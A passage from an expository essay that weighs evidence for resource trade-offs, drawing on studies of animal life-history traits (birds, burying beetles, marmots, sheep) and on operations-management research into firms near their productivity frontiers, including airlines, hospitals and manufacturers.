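These results may mean that the trade-offs exist but differences in acquisition mask them. Genetic correlations can have the same problem, because animals can also inherit differences in how well they find or use food. Chang and colleagues cite a model by Houle in which more genetic variants affect acquisition than allocation, and the genetic correlation is positive even though the traits compete for resources.

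Masking could also explain why biologists find better evidence of trade-offs when they compare species than when they compare individuals of one species. A tortoise and a mouse differ greatly in how they divide their resources between survival and breeding, while two mice may divide theirs in much the same way. When two mice do, s is small in the formula, and differences in T determine the sign of the correlation.

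The other possible explanation is that many of the supposed trade-offs don't exist. Two traits may draw on different resources, one may need very little, or there may be enough resources for both. Chang and colleagues conclude that genetic trade-offs may be either less common than biologists assume or harder to measure.

Bliard and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that without trade-offs, natural selection would produce "darwinian demons", organisms that do as well as possible at everything. No such organism exists, so something must stop selection from improving every trait at once. But the argument doesn't show which traits compete, or how strongly. Survival and fertility might each trade off against some third trait and hardly at all against each other.

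A positive correlation can't show whether a trade-off exists, because we would expect one whether the trade-off is absent or masked. If biologists explain every negative correlation as a trade-off and every positive one as a masked trade-off, no correlation could count against the theory. They need evidence that would differ if the trade-off were absent.

### Changing the split

One approach is to change how an animal divides its resources and measure the effect on both traits. In the model, moving an animal with 100 units from an even split to 60 and 40 raises its first trait by 10 and lowers its second by 10, however much other animals' totals vary. If the traits didn't compete, raising the first would leave the second unchanged.

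Ornithologists do something similar by adding chicks to nests. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* combines 46 papers on 30 bird species and compares these experiments with natural differences in clutch size. Birds that naturally laid larger clutches survived better, but parents whose broods the researchers enlarged survived slightly less well. We would expect this if healthier or better-fed birds lay more eggs and each extra chick still lowers its parents' chance of survival.

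However, the cost was small and had a negligible effect on the birds' overall reproductive success unless the brood exceeded the largest size found naturally in the species. The meta-analysis therefore supports masking but gives little evidence that this trade-off matters much within the natural range of brood sizes. Parents may also gather more food for an enlarged brood, so these experiments measure the total effect of extra chicks, which may be smaller than the cost would be if the food supply were fixed.

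### Fixing the resources

Researchers can also control the amount of resources each animal can divide. The burying beetle *Nicrophorus vespilloides* suits this approach because its young feed only on the small animal carcass on which it raises them. Researchers can therefore set the brood's total food supply by choosing the carcass.

Parents given the same amount of food for their young can still differ in their own resources. Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth (2024), in *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, analysed an experiment in which each parent had the same number of larvae and about 11 grams of carcass to feed them. Parents that cared for their young for longer also lived longer afterwards. The researchers infer that some parents began with more resources, because a trade-off between care and later survival would by itself have produced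 the opposite pattern. The evidence is modest, because the relationship was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035) and the amount of care observed on one day had no clear relationship with lifespan.

Richardson and Smiseth (2018), in *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages*, controlled the resources of 187 females at three stages of life. Each female got either a little or a lot of food as a larva, either a little or a lot in the week before breeding, and then either a small carcass of 3–8 grams or a large one of 23–28 grams. This produced eight groups, one for each combination.

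Richardson and Smiseth found no relationship between the number of larvae in a brood and the larvae's average mass (p = 0.20) when they ignored these differences. Pooling all the females had hidden the trade-off, which appeared when they took the differences into account. Larger broods had lighter larvae on small carcasses but not on large ones.

On the large carcasses, though, there may have been no trade-off to mask. Broods always finished the small carcasses, but 90 of the 106 broods on large ones left some food uneaten. Their situation was like that of the two projects with 28 units still unused, when either could grow without taking from the other. The experiment therefore supports both readings. Mixing the two carcass sizes masked a trade-off among the females with little food, while those with plenty showed no sign of one.

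Two other expected trade-offs did not appear. Females that laid more eggs didn't lay smaller ones, and those that raised heavier broods didn't die sooner, whether or not Richardson and Smiseth took resources into account. Differences in food at the three stages therefore can't explain why the trade-offs were missing. Egg laying may put little strain on a female who can feed from the carcass. Raising a heavy brood may have harmed females in ways that don't shorten life in a safe laboratory, such as by weakening their immunity, or some females may have made better use of the same food.

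Fixing the total also isn't enough if an animal divides it more than once. Suppose every female has 100 units and first allocates some of them to breeding, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 across females. Each female then divides that amount between the number and size of her young, with the same average split and variation as before. The amount allocated to breeding now takes the place of T, and its standard deviation is 30% of its mean. So the correlation between number and size is again +0.35, even though all the females have equal resources and each faces a strict trade-off. To reveal the trade-off, a researcher would also have to fix the amount allocated to breeding.

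### Looking for scarcity in the wild

Field biologists can rarely control what a wild animal eats, but conditions change from year to year. Bliard and colleagues propose a statistical model that lets the correlation between two traits vary with the environment, whereas older methods usually estimate a single correlation. If a shared limit causes the trade-off, the correlation should become more negative when food is scarce.

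They applied the model to long-term records of yellow-bellied marmots and Soay sheep, and report that it can detect trade-offs that appear only in particular environments. Earlier research on the sheep had already suggested such trade-offs, since breeding was especially harmful to ewes when the population was dense or the winter had been harsh.

A correlation that changes with conditions is better evidence than a single average, but it can still mislead. In a hard year, animals may differ more both in how much food they find and in how they divide it, and the differences in food found could hide the trade-off when it is most severe. The model also treats measurements of the same animal in different conditions as if they came from different animals, so it can't fully separate lasting differences between individuals from their responses to a bad year.

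## Evidence from firms near and far from their limits

Biologists can seldom tell how close a wild animal is to using all its resources. Researchers can estimate this for firms by comparing those with similar equipment and seeing how much the best of them produce.

Firms also pursue aims that are independent of each other. An airline, for example, wants good service and low costs, and making one worse doesn't by itself improve the other. But both often depend on the same planes, staff and money, so we would expect a badly run airline to be able to improve both at once, and a well-run one to have to choose between them.

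### Two kinds of limit

In *What is Strategy?* (1996), the business scholar Michael Porter describes a "productivity frontier", the most value a company can deliver at a given cost using the best available technology, skills, management methods and supplies. Companies below it can often improve in several ways at once. In the 1980s, for example, manufacturers that adopted the Japanese practice of switching machines quickly between products cut their costs and also improved what they offered customers. Porter calls the trade-off that managers had long seen between reducing defects and keeping costs down a false one, which existed only because factories were poorly run.

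Japanese companies were so far ahead of their rivals in that decade that they seemed able to win on both cost and quality indefinitely. Porter argues that this stopped working as the gap narrowed, and that they would have to make hard choices about what to offer and to whom. He also warns of "zero-sum competition" between companies that have copied each other's methods, which is different from a conflict between one company's own aims.

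Schmenner and Swink (1998), in *On theory in operations management*, distinguish two frontiers. A factory's asset frontier depends on its investments, such as buildings and machines. Its operating frontier depends on how managers choose to run those assets. A factory can reach its operating frontier while still well inside its asset frontier.

Suppose a factory's machines take four hours to switch from one product to another. Offering more products takes up production time, which raises costs. If managers find a way to switch in ten minutes, they can have more variety and lower costs with the same machines. The operating frontier has then moved outward, towards the asset frontier. Schmenner and Swink expect trade-offs to become more likely as the two frontiers get closer, because there is less to gain from better management. New machines can also move the asset frontier.

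The original trade-off between variety and cost was false only in that the factory had a better option nobody had yet tried.

### Why surveys of factories seldom find trade-offs

In 1969, the management scholar Wickham Skinner argued that a factory can't excel at everything, so its managers must decide which goals matter most. Researchers later tested this by checking whether factories that do well on one measure do badly on others, and most of the results showed that they don't.

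*Performance trade-offs in manufacturing plants* (Mapes, New and Szwejczewski, 1997) used data from Britain's Best Factory Awards to rank plants within their industries. Plants that ranked high on productivity also tended to rank high on consistent quality, reliable delivery, fast delivery and how often they introduced new products. *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?* (Rosenzweig and Easton, 2010) combined two decades of research in a meta-analysis and found that, on average, manufacturers did not report trade-offs between quality, delivery, flexibility and cost.

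This is good evidence that these aims don't conflict everywhere, but much weaker evidence about the frontier, because most of the studies compared different factories at a single time. Good management can raise every score, so differences in management between factories can hide a trade-off, just as differences in food can hide one between animals' traits. Rosenzweig and Easton discuss the limits of this design. They also found that the results depended on how researchers measured performance and on whether the factories had carried out improvement programmes.

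Sarmiento and Shukla (2011), in *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs*, argue that researchers had been looking for only one of two kinds of trade-off. The first, which they call a zero-sum trade-off, appears as a statistically significant negative correlation between two capabilities. In the second, a frontier trade-off, the capabilities are compatible up to some level and conflict only beyond it. A correlation across all firms can miss this kind, so researchers have to look separately at the best performers to find it.

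Ann and Ben face a trade-off on the frontier. Their scores rise together from (5, 5) to (5, 0), where they become locally zero-sum.

Researchers could use Sarmiento and Shukla's distinction to explain away any result, as they could with masked trade-offs in animals. To avoid this, they have to measure how close the firms are to their limits without looking at whether the firms made a trade-off.

### Ten American airlines

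Lapré and Scudder did this in *Performance improvement paths in the US airline industry* (2004). They followed ten US airlines from 1988 to 1998, measuring cost by the expense of flying one seat one mile and quality by the number of complaints per 100,000 passengers. To estimate how close an airline was to its asset frontier, they looked at how intensively it used its aircraft:

distance = (highest use − this airline's use) / (highest use − lowest use),

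where the highest and lowest are those observed up to that year among the airlines being compared. An airline that matches the highest use has a distance of 0, and one that matches the lowest has a distance of 1.

According to Porter, Southwest needed only 15 minutes at the gate between flights, so its planes spent more hours in the air than its rivals' did. Alaska's planes began the period spending more of the day on the ground, so it could hope to lower its cost per seat-mile by flying them for more hours a day, without necessarily making any passenger's journey worse. Southwest had already used up most of that opportunity. To reduce complaints by leaving more time between flights, for example, it would have to give up some of the flying hours that kept its costs low.

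Lapré and Scudder compared airline-years (one airline in one year) in which cost and complaints both fell with those in which one fell and the other rose. They left out those in which both rose. Airlines started an average of 0.345 from the frontier in the 41 airline-years with a trade-off, and 0.489 in the 35 with joint improvement. So trade-offs tended to begin closer to the frontier, as Schmenner and Swink predicted.

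Lapré and Scudder then used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an outcome varies with some other quantity. The coefficient on distance was −2.085, with a standard error of 0.928. To turn this into probabilities, we also need an intercept, and a value of about 1.04 fits the split of 41 to 35. The odds of a trade-off, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a joint improvement, are then

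odds = e^(1.04 − 2.085 × distance).

To see what this implies, suppose the most intensively used fleet flies 12 hours a day and the least intensively used flies 8:

| Hours flown per day | Distance | Chance of a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 74% |
| 11 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 37% |
| 8 | 1 | 26% |

The odds of a trade-off are about eight times as high at the top of the table as at the bottom, but this estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about −3.90 to −0.27, which corresponds to a factor between 1.3 and about 50. The 76 observations come from only ten airlines, and successive years at one airline probably resemble each other, so the real uncertainty may be even larger.

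Most observations also fall well inside the two extremes. The implied chance of a trade-off is 58% at a distance of 0.345, the average starting point for trade-off years, and 51% at 0.489, the average for years of joint improvement. Knowing an airline's distance from the frontier would therefore have helped only a little in predicting what it would do next.

### What the airline figures can bear

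The 74% chance of a trade-off should be compared with what chance alone would produce. If cost and complaints each rose or fell at random, like two separate coin tosses, half of all years would bring a trade-off, a quarter a joint improvement, and a quarter a worse result on both measures. Excluding that last quarter, two-thirds of the remaining years would be trade-offs. The airlines' overall figure was lower, at 54%, so the evidence for a frontier comes from how the share changes with distance from the frontier, not from its overall size.

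On a true frontier, every year with any improvement would have to be a trade-off, so the share would be 100%. The estimate of 74% suggests that airlines with a distance of 0 usually still had some room for joint improvement. This isn't surprising, because the measure covers only how intensively an airline uses its aircraft, compared with the most intensive use any airline had yet achieved. An airline with a distance of 0 could still waste fuel or lose luggage.

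Several airlines operating near the frontier later improved both cost and quality. They may have found better ways to run the same fleet or invested in a better one, and either would be compatible with the theory. But the same thing would happen if aircraft use were a poor guide to an airline's real limits, and the regression can't show which explanation is right.

Leaving out the years when both measures got worse is reasonable for one purpose, because joint losses are possible even on the frontier. But it means 74% is not the chance of a trade-off in any given year. If the records are complete, the ten airlines had 100 year-to-year changes over this period, so about 24 were left out.

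Aircraft use also directly affects cost, one of the outcomes. If an airline's planes are exceptionally busy one year, they are likely to be less busy the next, because exceptional years are rare. The airline then has fewer seat-miles over which to spread its fixed costs, so its cost per seat-mile tends to rise. This would make joint improvements less common after busy years even if airlines had no frontier. A measure of closeness to the frontier that didn't directly affect cost would give a cleaner test.

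### Later studies of airlines

Two later studies examined the same question in Australia. In *Testing an integrated model of operations capabilities*, Nand, Singh and Power (2013) tracked cost, quality, delivery and flexibility at the country's four major airlines. The airlines appeared to make trade-offs when their operating and asset frontiers were close together, and showed signs of improving on several measures when their asset frontiers were expanding substantially. The study found only indirect evidence that a wide gap between the frontiers allows joint improvement. Nand, Singh and Power describe their results as "some support" for Schmenner and Swink's theory, which seems right for a sample of four.

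Nand, Singh and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Examining trade-offs in the airline industry*, studied every airline that flew domestic routes in Australia over a ten-year period. They found that the efficient airlines were trading off capabilities and that these trade-offs were associated with market success. So an airline that can no longer improve everything may still do well by choosing what its customers care about most. Both studies concern the same small industry, however, so the second isn't fully independent confirmation of the first.

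### Hospitals that went the other way

Nand and ONeill (2022), in *Examining Strategy Improvements in Hospitals*, applied Lapré and Scudder's approach to 17 large public hospitals in Australia between 2011 and 2016. They measured quality by the rate of bloodstream infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and cost by the average expense of a standard unit of care. To estimate closeness to the frontier, they used the percentage of emergency patients whom a hospital treated on time. They then grouped the hospitals by how their results had changed:

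| Hospitals | Quality | Cost | Average distance from frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Improved | Improved | 110.8 |
| 7 | Improved | Worsened | 126.8 |
| 4 | Worsened | Worsened | 160.0 |

The hospitals nearest the frontier were the ones that improved on both measures, the opposite of what Nand and ONeill had predicted. They call this surprising when they present the groups, but their abstract contradicts the figures in the table. There, they describe the hospitals nearest the frontier as making a trade-off on cost and those farther away as tending to improve on both measures.

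The result may be due more to the measure than to how hospitals work. Treating emergency patients on time is itself good performance, so well-managed hospitals would probably do well on it and on cost and infections too. The measure may even show unused capacity where there is none, because a hospital with every bed full may have to make emergency patients wait, and it would then seem far from its limits. The distances are also hard to interpret, because the formula Nand and ONeill give can't produce a number above 1.

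They offer another explanation, based on a theory that firms should build up quality first and lower their costs afterwards. On this view, the seven hospitals in the middle group were paying for better quality and might later improve both quality and cost. That is possible, but the frontier predicts the opposite order, with joint improvements first and trade-offs later. A hospital that behaved this way would either be investing to move its frontier or have been well inside it all along.

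### Factories and best practices

Sousa, Camanho and colleagues (2023), in *Best practices, performance advantage and trade-offs*, estimated the frontier from firms' results instead of from how heavily they used their equipment. Their sample was 238 small and medium-sized firms from a 2013–2014 international survey of manufacturers, all making metal products or machinery in high-income countries. Managers rated their own firm's quality, cost, delivery and flexibility on five-point scales.

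The researchers used data envelopment analysis to find the frontier. This method gives each firm the weights that make its weighted total highest relative to the other firms' totals. Suppose four factories score (5, 2), (4, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3) on cost and quality, with higher numbers better. Each of the first three has the highest total under some set of weights, so each is on the frontier and scores 100%. The factory at (3, 3) scores 75%, because the total for (4, 4) is one-third higher under any weights.

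Among the real firms, 22 were on the frontier, and the average score was about 84%. Eight of the 22 had a positive weight on only one of the four measures, so a high rating on that measure alone was enough to put them there. Such firms may be only weakly efficient, meaning they could improve on another measure without doing worse on any. Sousa and colleagues checked this with a stricter method, and its scores were very close to the originals (correlation 0.97).

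Firms that made more use of quality management, lean production and systematic product development were closer to the frontier. Firms that had put more effort into these practices over the previous three years had improved on more of the four measures. But the effort helped less in firms that were closer to the frontier, as the theory predicts. This interaction was statistically significant but small. Including it raised the share of variation that the model explained from 16.4% to 18.8%, by one common measure.

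The timing makes this result harder to interpret. Lapré and Scudder measured distance before each change, whereas Sousa and colleagues measured it at the end of the three years and assumed that the frontier had hardly moved. A firm that has just improved on everything tends to end up near the frontier, and firms near it had improved on more measures than the rest. The managers also reported the changes from memory.

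Sousa and colleagues then compared firms scoring at least 95% with the others. Among the lower-scoring firms, every statistically significant correlation between the four measures was positive. Among the higher-scoring firms, there were fewer positive correlations and some negative ones, mainly between cost and quality and between quality and flexibility. This looks like the pattern Sarmiento and Shukla had told researchers to look for, but selecting firms with high totals can create negative correlations between unrelated scores. Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes some negative correlations likely for firms on the frontier. The finding that best practices have a weaker effect near the frontier is therefore more informative than these correlations, despite its problems with timing.

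That effect was less clear when they repeated the analysis on other firms:

| Firms | Number | Do best practices help less near the frontier? | Stronger trade-offs near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller metal and machinery firms | 238 | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller electronics and electrical firms | 70 | Only at the 10% significance level | Limited support |
| Large metal and machinery firms | 95 | No | Good support |

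The two extra samples were smaller and their firms had more similar scores, so the researchers were less likely to detect an effect. They regard the results as consistent with the main analysis, but the interaction did not appear among large firms, which is still a reason for caution.

### Firms that seem good at everything

Some researchers doubt that the frontier explains much about leading companies. In *Impact pathways*, Wiengarten, Durach and colleagues (2022) note that the theory has not been robustly confirmed. From discussions with executives and close work with the airline group Lufthansa, they conclude that world-class businesses seem able to do well on all the main measures at once. These companies appear to shift their attention between capabilities as circumstances change, and don't accept that they have to sacrifice one for the others.

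This evidence consists mostly of managers' impressions, and it compares companies with their competitors. A company can beat every rival on cost, quality and speed and still face a trade-off in its own next decision. To challenge the theory, we would need to find companies already close to their limits that kept improving on everything without new technology, new investment or better methods.

*A note on 'beyond the trade-off and cumulative capabilities models'* reanalyses data from a paper that concluded firms don't use Skinner's trade-off model in practice. It finds some firms that may perform well across several capabilities, but also plenty of evidence that fits the model. Firms that perform well across several capabilities can exist in the same industry as firms that face trade-offs if some have more room for improvement, or better equipment, than others.

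Wiengarten and colleagues also suggest that leading companies may still face trade-offs, but between what customers notice and the company's effects on the environment and society. Customers can judge price, quality and delivery for themselves but can rarely see these other effects, so companies may neglect them. A study that measures only cost and quality would record a joint improvement, even if the company had achieved it by polluting more.
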